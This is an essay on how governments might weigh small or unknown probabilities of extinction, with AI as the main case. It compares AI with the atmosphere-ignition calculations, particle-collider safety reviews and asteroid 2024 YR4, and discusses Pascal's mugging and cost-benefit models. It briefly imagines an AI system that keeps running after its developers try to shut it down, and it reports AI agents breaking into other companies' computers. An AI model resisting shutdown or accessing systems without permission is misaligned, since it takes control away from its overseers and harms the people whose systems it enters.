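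Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure of three in a million, because Compton never corrected a published claim that he had gambled with everybody's life. If so, the figure is evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, not of how likely a bomb was to ignite the atmosphere. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting those odds.

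A small group of scientists in a secret wartime project decided that theoretical calculations were enough for the test to go ahead. The 1946 report nevertheless recommends further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. According to a note by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan published, Teller had another group redo the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that ignition would require the oceans to contain 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and a bomb vastly larger than any ever built.

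As with AI, some of the people building the technology raised the alarm and then assessed the danger themselves. But the physicists could assume the worst value physics allowed for an unknown quantity and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody can do this for AI, because no theory sets an upper limit on what a more capable system could do. RAND attempted something similar in its study of extinction methods, but couldn't rule out engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet.

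In his article, Bethe expected future bombs to be safe in this respect too, but considered a detailed new assessment "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved design. AI developers are in much the same position whenever they train a more capable model, because evidence that the previous model was safe may not apply to the new one.

### Particle colliders and Kent's criticism

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, before it started, newspapers and magazines reported fears that it might destroy the planet. Physicists looked most closely at the possibility that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that would convert the nuclei it met into more of itself until nothing else was left. They had convincing theoretical reasons to think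 that dangerous strangelets don't exist. They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory, and found some in the Moon. Cosmic rays have been striking it for 4.5 billion years, many with more energy than any collider can produce, and it hasn't turned into strange matter.

The Moon is an imperfect substitute for a collider. A fast-moving strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be less likely to react with the matter around it than the slow one that two beams meeting head-on could produce. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes another weakness that Kent identified. The argument relied on collisions of iron nuclei, which are relatively common in cosmic rays, but gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy.

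A second group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, considered strangelets made when cosmic rays collide with one another in space. Magnetic fields would slow these strangelets down, and newly forming stars would absorb them and be destroyed. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, the group put the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over its planned ten years at below two in 100 million. But Kent noticed that strangelets lasting between a millionth of a second and a million years could be deadly in a laboratory, yet almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects.

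All of these figures are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that they are not estimates. Each is the largest risk compatible with what people have observed, and the true risk may be zero. If a given level of danger at RHIC implies that the Moon should have suffered λ fatal events by now, the Moon's chance of having survived is e^−λ. Busza and colleagues, whose review Brookhaven used to justify going ahead, set their bounds at λ = 1, which gives the Moon a 37% chance of survival. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires a λ of about 3, which would make the bound about three times as high.

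Kent mainly objects to physicists calling these bounds reassuring. With six billion people alive at the time, a two in 100 million chance of killing everyone corresponds to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from Busza and colleagues, one in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000. He argues that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a bound of that size can't be enough by itself to justify the experiment.

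Some of the reassurances about the RHIC collider were plainly wrong. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Under their own limit of two in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period could be as high as 63%. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed their claims about what counted as safe and relied on the theoretical arguments.

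Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled up to six billion deaths, the same tolerance allows a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, he arrives at about 10⁻²².

Álvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But Kent was only asking whether the bound was enough to show that the experiment was safe. The criticism would be right if he were predicting 120 deaths. Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ standard is harder to defend because it leaves out the benefits of research, as he partly concedes. He also accepts that so strict a rule might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

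Brookhaven's managers and the US government decided whether to run RHIC, relying on physicists the laboratory had chosen. Kent understands that the government approved it partly because of the original review, and he knows of no attempt to seek approval again after the review was revised. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. His proposal applies at least as strongly to AI companies, because they have far more money at stake than Brookhaven did. The cosmic-ray argument doesn't apply to AI, because there is no natural record of superintelligences comparable to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions.

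### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

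A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A safety report on the end of the world presumably gets more checking than an ordinary paper, but it would need vastly more to make errors as rare as one in a billion.

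Excellent scientists also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos physicists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The yield was at least 1.9 times the prediction, an error larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the ignition report. The report's margin was tolerable only because the temperature was out of reach and the inputs were already extreme.

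RHIC's safety case had a flaw too. It relied on the survival of the Earth and Moon, which is weaker evidence than it looks because people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected for it and calculated a bound on the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. This was lower than the bound from Dar and colleagues, so the flaw had not led people to underestimate the danger.

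The total depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is usually the hardest term to estimate. In the worked example, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million would reduce the total to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their formula shows why a government can't take an estimate of one in a billion at face value, but it doesn't supply a trustworthy replacement.

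The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that would still hold if the first failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would not destroy Earth. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If black holes didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and Earth would already have stopped charged ones produced by cosmic rays and survived. If both arguments failed, a black hole would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the real figure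 must be higher.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though one of them, Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was, and recommended more analysis. CERN ran the collider without settling whether the risk met that limit.

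Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. It tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher, and to lower a very high one. Suppose one person argues that the risk of extinction from AI is one in a million and another argues that it is 10%. Suppose also that each argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The first estimate then rises to about 0.1%, a thousandfold increase, while the second falls only to 9.1%.

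Applying this correction to a forecaster's credence can count the same doubt twice. A physicist's calculation leaves out the chance that the physicist has made a mistake, but a forecaster's credence ought to include it already. The correction therefore matters most for people who claim to have proved that AI can't cause extinction, and least for a superforecaster who says 0.38% after thinking about how they might be wrong.

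*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the objection that AI is too different from earlier catastrophes because it has no objective probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that imprecise, contested expert judgement is common and unavoidable in risk management. This is a good reason not to wait for exact numbers. But the engineers had found damage to seals from earlier flights, which is much closer to the event they feared than anything people have seen from AI.

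### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested judging colliders by an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. The probability of an asteroid 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ per year, and the impact might well kill everyone. Kent rejects the test because he thinks one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid. He also points out that people may be able to reduce the risk from asteroids.

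Astronomers have agreed on when an asteroid deserves attention. A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten human survival. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

Gravity is so well understood that the only serious uncertainty about asteroid 2024 YR4 was its exact path. A few nights of observations fit many slightly different orbits, and the probability of impact was the share of those orbits that hit the Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that this share grew at first as new observations came in. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. If every point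 is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

The real estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 behaved in the same way. It passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked on 18 February, at 2.8% according to Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero* and at more than 3% according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004% (IAWN, *Final Notification*, 2025). The 3% estimate was still a fair summary of the observations available at the time, and most asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting us will miss.

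The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had decided in advance to issue a notification when an asteroid's chance of impact reaches 1%. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculate that probability. Astronomers also rate asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which calls for attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away. It returned to level 0 once its chance of impact had dropped below one in 1,000, according to *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*.

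In February 2025, nobody had to argue about whether a 1% chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was worth worrying about. The first response was also cheap, consisting mostly of notifying people and making more observations. Within two months, those observations had ruled out a significant threat to Earth. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still gave a 1.7% chance of a lunar impact, which observations with the James Webb Space Telescope reduced to zero only in March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026).

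Governments could likewise agree in advance on what would trigger a response to AI, but they couldn't use the 1% threshold, because no three centres would calculate the same probability of extinction. The trigger would have to be something people can observe, such as an AI system that keeps running after its developers try to shut it down.

More observation settled the question for asteroid 2024 YR4, but it may not do so for AI. The asteroid stayed on the same orbit while astronomers measured it, so every measurement brought them closer to the answer. AI developers keep changing the systems that evaluators are trying to measure, and a thorough study of one model may be out of date by the time evaluators finish it. How dangerous AI becomes also depends on how governments and companies respond to warnings, whereas the asteroid's path in 2025 did not depend on what people believed about it.

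## Weighing severity against a small or unknown probability

Astronomers issue notifications about asteroids when the probability of an impact reaches 1%. If something could kill everyone, most people would want to hear about it at a much lower probability. Much of the case for acting on AI extinction scenarios starts from this intuition. It is hard to decide how low the probability can go, or how little people can know about it, before severity no longer justifies acting.

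### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price turned the intuition into a slogan, *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the greater the possible damage, the lower the likelihood at which people should take a risk seriously. His argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer people should be before they risk making it.
2. Wrongly dismissing a real extinction risk could cost every human life.
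3. People may therefore set such a risk aside only if its probability is extremely low.
4. Some of the leading AI researchers think the risk is real, and those who dismiss it haven't shown that its probability is that low.
5. Institutions that influence policy should therefore take it seriously.

Price uses an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Emergency room staff investigate many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks AI resembles the emergency room case. In 2023 he called it little short of reckless for the journal *Nature* to urge people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", because its editors could not have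 had the expertise to justify the certainty such a dismissal requires.

The comparison works well for measures that impose little burden, because a false alarm in an emergency room leads to a few tests and some worry. A law that forbids people to train AI systems is more like a criminal conviction, which requires strong proof, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions for much the same reason. Who has to prove what therefore depends on what the government proposes to do. Price himself made the modest recommendation that one research community work on AI's immediate and long-term risks together.

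His argument also needs a figure for "extremely low". He suggests using the accident rate in commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But this is a rate per flight, and it isn't obvious whether the equivalent of a flight for AI is a single model, a year of development or the whole technology. A one in 10 million chance of killing 8.3 billion people means 830 expected deaths. Kent's standard for particle colliders was about a hundred million times stricter.

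A threshold of one in 10 million is easy to accept for deciding when to investigate an extinction risk. Using the same threshold to decide whether to permit a system would probably stop advanced AI altogether, because no safety argument about such a complicated system could be reliable to one part in 10 million.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it.

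Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee what AI will bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He thinks people who argue about the subject long enough talk themselves into an illusion of predictability. He also thinks they become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would function.

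Alexander considers three sound arguments that Cowen may be making. One is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so the chance is low unless somebody proves otherwise. In response, Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. There are no past starships to compare it with, and he thinks the same is true of machines more intelligent than people. The estimate would depend on whether somebody counted a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe out humanity or the dozen or so times that a more intelligent kind of human replaced its predecessor.

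Cowen may instead mean that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. But that number depends on how people divide up the other futures, and anyone could halve it by listing another hundred. The remaining possibility is that he treats the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

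These are good objections to treating ignorance as safety, but Cowen's essay doesn't simply conclude that all will be well. He expects a great deal of disruption, supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme. His main reason for going ahead, which Alexander leaves out, is that the unusually stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so a country that holds AI back would also face radical uncertainty, but without AI's benefits. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that a pause would let China take the lead and that international cooperation is unrealistic.

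Cowen is right to argue about policy by comparing two courses of action. But his comparison relies on several predictions about China, diplomacy and the benefits of AI, and a radical agnostic shouldn't be very confident in any of them. His prediction about diplomacy already looks a little too pessimistic. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, although talks are a long way from a treaty.

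Some predictions are also easier to make than others. A reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that an engineer can say a certain design of nuclear power plant might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power. Cowen has a stronger argument about the downsides of intervention. The episode description in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) says he finds people worried about AI too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. People can share that concern whatever they think about prediction.

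Alexander says that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule gives inconsistent results for AI, because it would assign 50% each to extinction, survival under the permanent control of machines and a golden age, which adds up to 150%. His own estimate of 33% for extinction can't come from uncertainty alone, as he recognises, so it has to depend on his specific arguments about AI.

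### A break-even calculation

If nobody can agree on the probability of extinction, an official can calculate a policy's break-even reduction, the smallest drop in that probability that would justify the policy's cost. As an illustration, suppose each life is worth $1 million, well below the values American agencies use. The deaths of 8.3 billion people would then be a loss of $8.3 × 10¹⁵. A $10 billion research programme would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 10¹⁰ ÷ (8.3 × 10¹⁵), or about 1 in 830,000. A restriction on AI that costs $5 trillion in lost output would have to lower it by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,660.

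The total loss is roughly 70 times the world's annual output, which is more than the world could pay. The costs per person are easier to judge. The research programme costs about $1.20 per person worldwide. The restriction costs about $600 per person and cuts each person's chance of being killed by AI by 1 in 1,660.

This calculation depends on how much the policy changes the probability of extinction. p(doom) only limits how large that change can be. The table shows what share of the extinction risk each policy would have to remove.

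| Extinction risk without the policy | $10 billion programme | $5 trillion restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0012% of it | 0.6% of it |
| 1% | 0.012% of it | 6% of it |
| 0.1% | 0.12% of it | 60% of it |
| One in a million | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could therefore support the restriction if it were very effective, while someone who puts it at 10% should oppose the restriction if it would do nothing. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may also agree on the research programme, because both think it would remove more than a tiny fraction of the risk.

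Nobody has measured how much any policy would change the probability of extinction, and a policy could raise it. A restriction might let less careful developers take the lead. Some economists suggest that a society passing through a dangerous stage of development should speed up, to spend less time in it. Suppose a restriction costing $5 trillion has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.6. The expected reduction is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 percentage points, so the policy barely breaks even, even though it would probably lower the risk.

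Cheap programmes pass this test almost too easily. If the $10 billion programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is 1 in 500,000, which is more than enough to pass. But no official can tell 51% from 49% on this kind of question. With stakes so large, slight, unverifiable optimism about a programme is enough to justify it on paper. The calculation is more useful for expensive policies, because their supporters have to specify a substantial effect and explain how the policy would produce it.

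### Spending on behalf of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* weighs the costs and benefits of a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. About 80% of this would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations or foreigners.

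Most of this money would not go to AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and they think the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for preventing another Covid-19. On their assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Such a catastrophe could leave more than three billion survivors, so the calculation doesn't depend on extinction. They call the 0.1-point reduction in risk plausible, but this is a judgement, and they offer no measurement to support it.

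Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, explicitly models the effect of spending. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per head.

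In one economic model's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the original risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. Both amounts are very large, even though the model assumes people care only about themselves.

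The same model can also recommend spending nothing. As an approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years of spending × value of the lives at stake > 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the lives at stake are those threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example this gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, it gives 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero. An extinction risk of one in 1,000 is ten thousand times above Price's bar, so people can have good reason to take a risk seriously and still find nothing worth buying against it.

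Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Nobody knows whether safety research is as effective as he assumes, and the first few billion dollars could easily achieve much more or much less.

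Jones assumes that companies will develop AI. Deciding whether they should means weighing the extinction risk against the benefits a halt would give up, which could include longer lives. In an earlier paper, he found that people might reasonably accept quite a large extinction risk if AI would also reduce deaths from other causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the more cautious conclusion that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up the technology if the risk couldn't be eliminated.

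Much of this disagreement is about how far extra wealth can increase happiness. If there is a limit, even enormous growth can't improve a comfortable life enough to make up for a substantial chance of losing it. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about refraining can be overturned only if there is no limit, and even then their planner would pay very large sums for safety.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. Sceptics often compare worries about AI with this argument, known as Pascal's wager. In a debate speech transcribed as *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, Stevinson (2024) argues that both rely on a terrible outcome and neglect how improbable it is.

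Extinction is a finite loss, but an argument can go wrong in the same way with finite stakes, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, invented a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim pays. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and offers to return with far more the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, which is too low to justify the trade. The mugger then claims magic powers and raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by Pascal's tiny credence, is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal has to pay by his own rule.

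One way for Pascal to resist the mugger is to believe larger promises less. He says that he would be much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, and Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's credence shrinks at least as fast as the offer grows, no offer will be large enough.

Counting only people alive today gives an argument about AI extinction a defence against Pascal's mugger, because the stakes cannot exceed 8.3 billion lives. In the illustrative calculation, a policy said to lower the risk by one in a trillion justifies spending at most $8,300. The mugger has a stronger case if future people count. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks only for a pint of beer, and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday action will affect it.

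Even with the stakes capped, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of extinction is worth $8.3 billion, and anyone can invent many stories that claim such an effect. These stories can also support opposite policies. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that alien warships might be coming to demolish the Earth, and that rapid AI development might be humanity's only hope. Nobody can prove this false. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, since a rival god might punish believers. If two opposing stories have equally little support, they cancel out.

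The commenter's fleet of warships offsets the worry about AI only if the evidence for both is equally poor. Nobody has seen the fleet, while companies are spending billions of dollars trying to build AI that outperforms people, and their agents have already broken into other companies' computers. People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether it resembles Alexander's starship, which is visible through a telescope, or the commenter's unseen fleet.

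Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, perhaps Price's one in 10 million. Governments do something similar when they treat very small risks as negligible. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. A risk of one in 20 million a year is below Price's figure, but over 20 years it adds up to one in a million, which is above it. Many individually negligible risks can also add up to a serious one.

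Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers how much it helps Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Governments have a practical reason to do the same. If officials rank a hundred proposals by guessed effects on the risk of extinction, the top-ranked proposal will often be the one whose effect was most overestimated. Lowering the estimates with the least evidence would reduce this problem without treating small probabilities as zero.

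### Are the probabilities tiny?

Most people who want action on AI say their argument isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that many warnings about superintelligence now assume, without justification, that it will be built. According to Newport, people worried about existential risk began by arguing that even an exceedingly rare event could be worth preparing for if it was bad enough. They spent years working out what a rogue superintelligence would do if it existed. After ChatGPT came out, many of them started to write as if it would exist, without ever explaining how anyone would build it. He compares them to a speaker at a bioethics conference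 who discusses fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before showing that anyone can clone one.

One of Newport's readers replied that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and disagreed mainly about whether it would take five years or 15, it would be sensible to discuss fences. The reader, a safety researcher, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence but still considers roughly even odds of it within 20 years reasonable, and so rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager. Some of Newport's evidence is also dated. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged the previous month. That figure weakens the objection that "nobody has any idea how to build it", although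 it is a company's account of its own product, and writing code under supervision is far short of designing a superintelligence.

A more serious doubt is that "not tiny" may reflect people's ignorance rather than the evidence. The forum writer bgarfinkel points out that the existential risks that worry specialists most also tend to be the hardest to analyse. When people first hear of such a danger, they may reasonably put its probability at around 10%. Physicists could lower that estimate for asteroids and the ignition of the atmosphere because those risks are easy enough to analyse. Nobody has been able to do this for AI, so people may simply have kept their initial estimate.

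This is a good reason to distrust 10% as a finding, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower. If 10% is a fair starting estimate for a class of frightening ideas, close study should make about nine in ten of them look harmless and the tenth look very dangerous. Until somebody does that study, 10% remains the right average. This gives governments a strong reason to fund research that could distinguish the dangerous ideas from the harmless ones.

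From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* rejects the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster a probability of at least 1%. It points out that the chance of all heads is below one in a million for 20 coins and below one in a trillion for 40. Very low probabilities can therefore be reasonable, but this example relies on independent flips with known odds. The essay itself says that large systems often push probabilities towards 1 as well as 0. Its argument shows that estimates of AI extinction need not be at least 1%, but not that they should be near zero.

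The reply that the probabilities aren't tiny has another weakness, even if the probability of extinction is 10%. Pascal hands over his wallet because of what paying might achieve, so the comparable question for a government is how much its policy would change the risk. A research programme might change a 10% risk by only one in a million. Supporters of a policy therefore can't answer the comparison with Pascal just by citing surveys with alarming estimates. They also need a reason to think the policy would noticeably reduce the risk, which is easier to find for a ban that governments can enforce than for a single research grant.

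Small effects aren't automatically suspect, though. One vote almost never decides a national election, and the EA Forum's page argues that working to prevent an existential catastrophe is not fundamentally different from voting. Many small contributions can add up to a large one. But voters know roughly how votes decide an election, and nobody has a comparable account of how safety research would prevent extinction.

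### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's criticism

Climate economists have also debated whether society should pay without limit to avoid improbable disasters. Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), studied losses with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an extreme loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. He showed that people who learn about an unfamiliar system from limited data should expect fat tails, because they are unsure even how variable the system is. Under common assumptions about how much people suffer as they get poorer, the expected loss can then be infinite, which implies that society should in principle give up almost everything it has now to protect itself.

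Suppose a catastrophe might reduce everyone's consumption to a tenth of its present level, or to a hundredth, or a thousandth, and so on without end. If each outcome is a tenth as likely as the one before but ten times as bad, each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each outcome were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, and still ten times as bad, the total would be only about 11% more than the first outcome contributes.

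In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result, an infinite expected loss from a small chance of catastrophe, holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly enough as they get worse, and suffering has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these assumptions imply that people would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of total ruin, yet societies spend only modest sums on looking for asteroids. Weitzman accepted that putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation would make the expected loss finite, but it would then depend heavily on the value chosen.

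If only living people count, the loss from AI extinction is limited to 8.3 billion lives, each with a finite value, so Weitzman's infinite expected loss doesn't arise. An infinite expected loss would also be little help to a government comparing policies, because it would stay infinite under any policy that left some of the fat tail in place.

Nordhaus's criticism does not refute the more modest claim that, when losses have a fat tail, a few very improbable outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. Officials who plan for the most likely harm from AI could then overlook most of that loss. To plan for the tail, however, they still have to choose a probability distribution for the losses.

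### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, a loss governments seldom consider. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny's observation that risk assessments rarely value the existence of future generations.

Counting future generations can greatly increase the estimated loss from extinction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the Large Hadron Collider, first values extinction at $5 million for each person alive, or $3 × 10¹⁶ for six billion people. It rejects the judge Richard Posner's practice of using a lower value per life when the probability of death is very small. The study then considers valuing each year of each person's life at $129,000, with a constant population, for as long as the Earth lasts. If that were a billion years, the loss would be about $8 × 10²³. Lowering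 the risk of extinction by 1 in 7 billion would then be worth roughly $110 trillion, about a year of the world's present output.

Discounting almost completely reverses this. At 3% a year, a rate some American agencies use, an endless series of such years is worth only about 33 times the first one, or $2.6 × 10¹⁶, slightly less than the value of the people alive at the start. So whether future generations dominate the calculation depends mainly on whether a life counts for less because it comes later. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, but many philosophers see no reason to discount lives.

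Counting future people also makes extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. If only living people matter, an event that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, and preventing likelier but smaller catastrophes may be a better use of money. If future people matter equally, saving the last 1% matters far more than saving any other 1%, because the survivors could rebuild, so it is more important to know whether an AI catastrophe would leave anyone alive.

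Counting future generations could also change the answer on halting AI. For people alive today, a 20-year delay might mean dying before AI produces a cure. Over a billion years, such a delay hardly matters, and a small reduction in the chance of extinction is easily worth it. Future generations also strengthen the case for spending to reduce that chance. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

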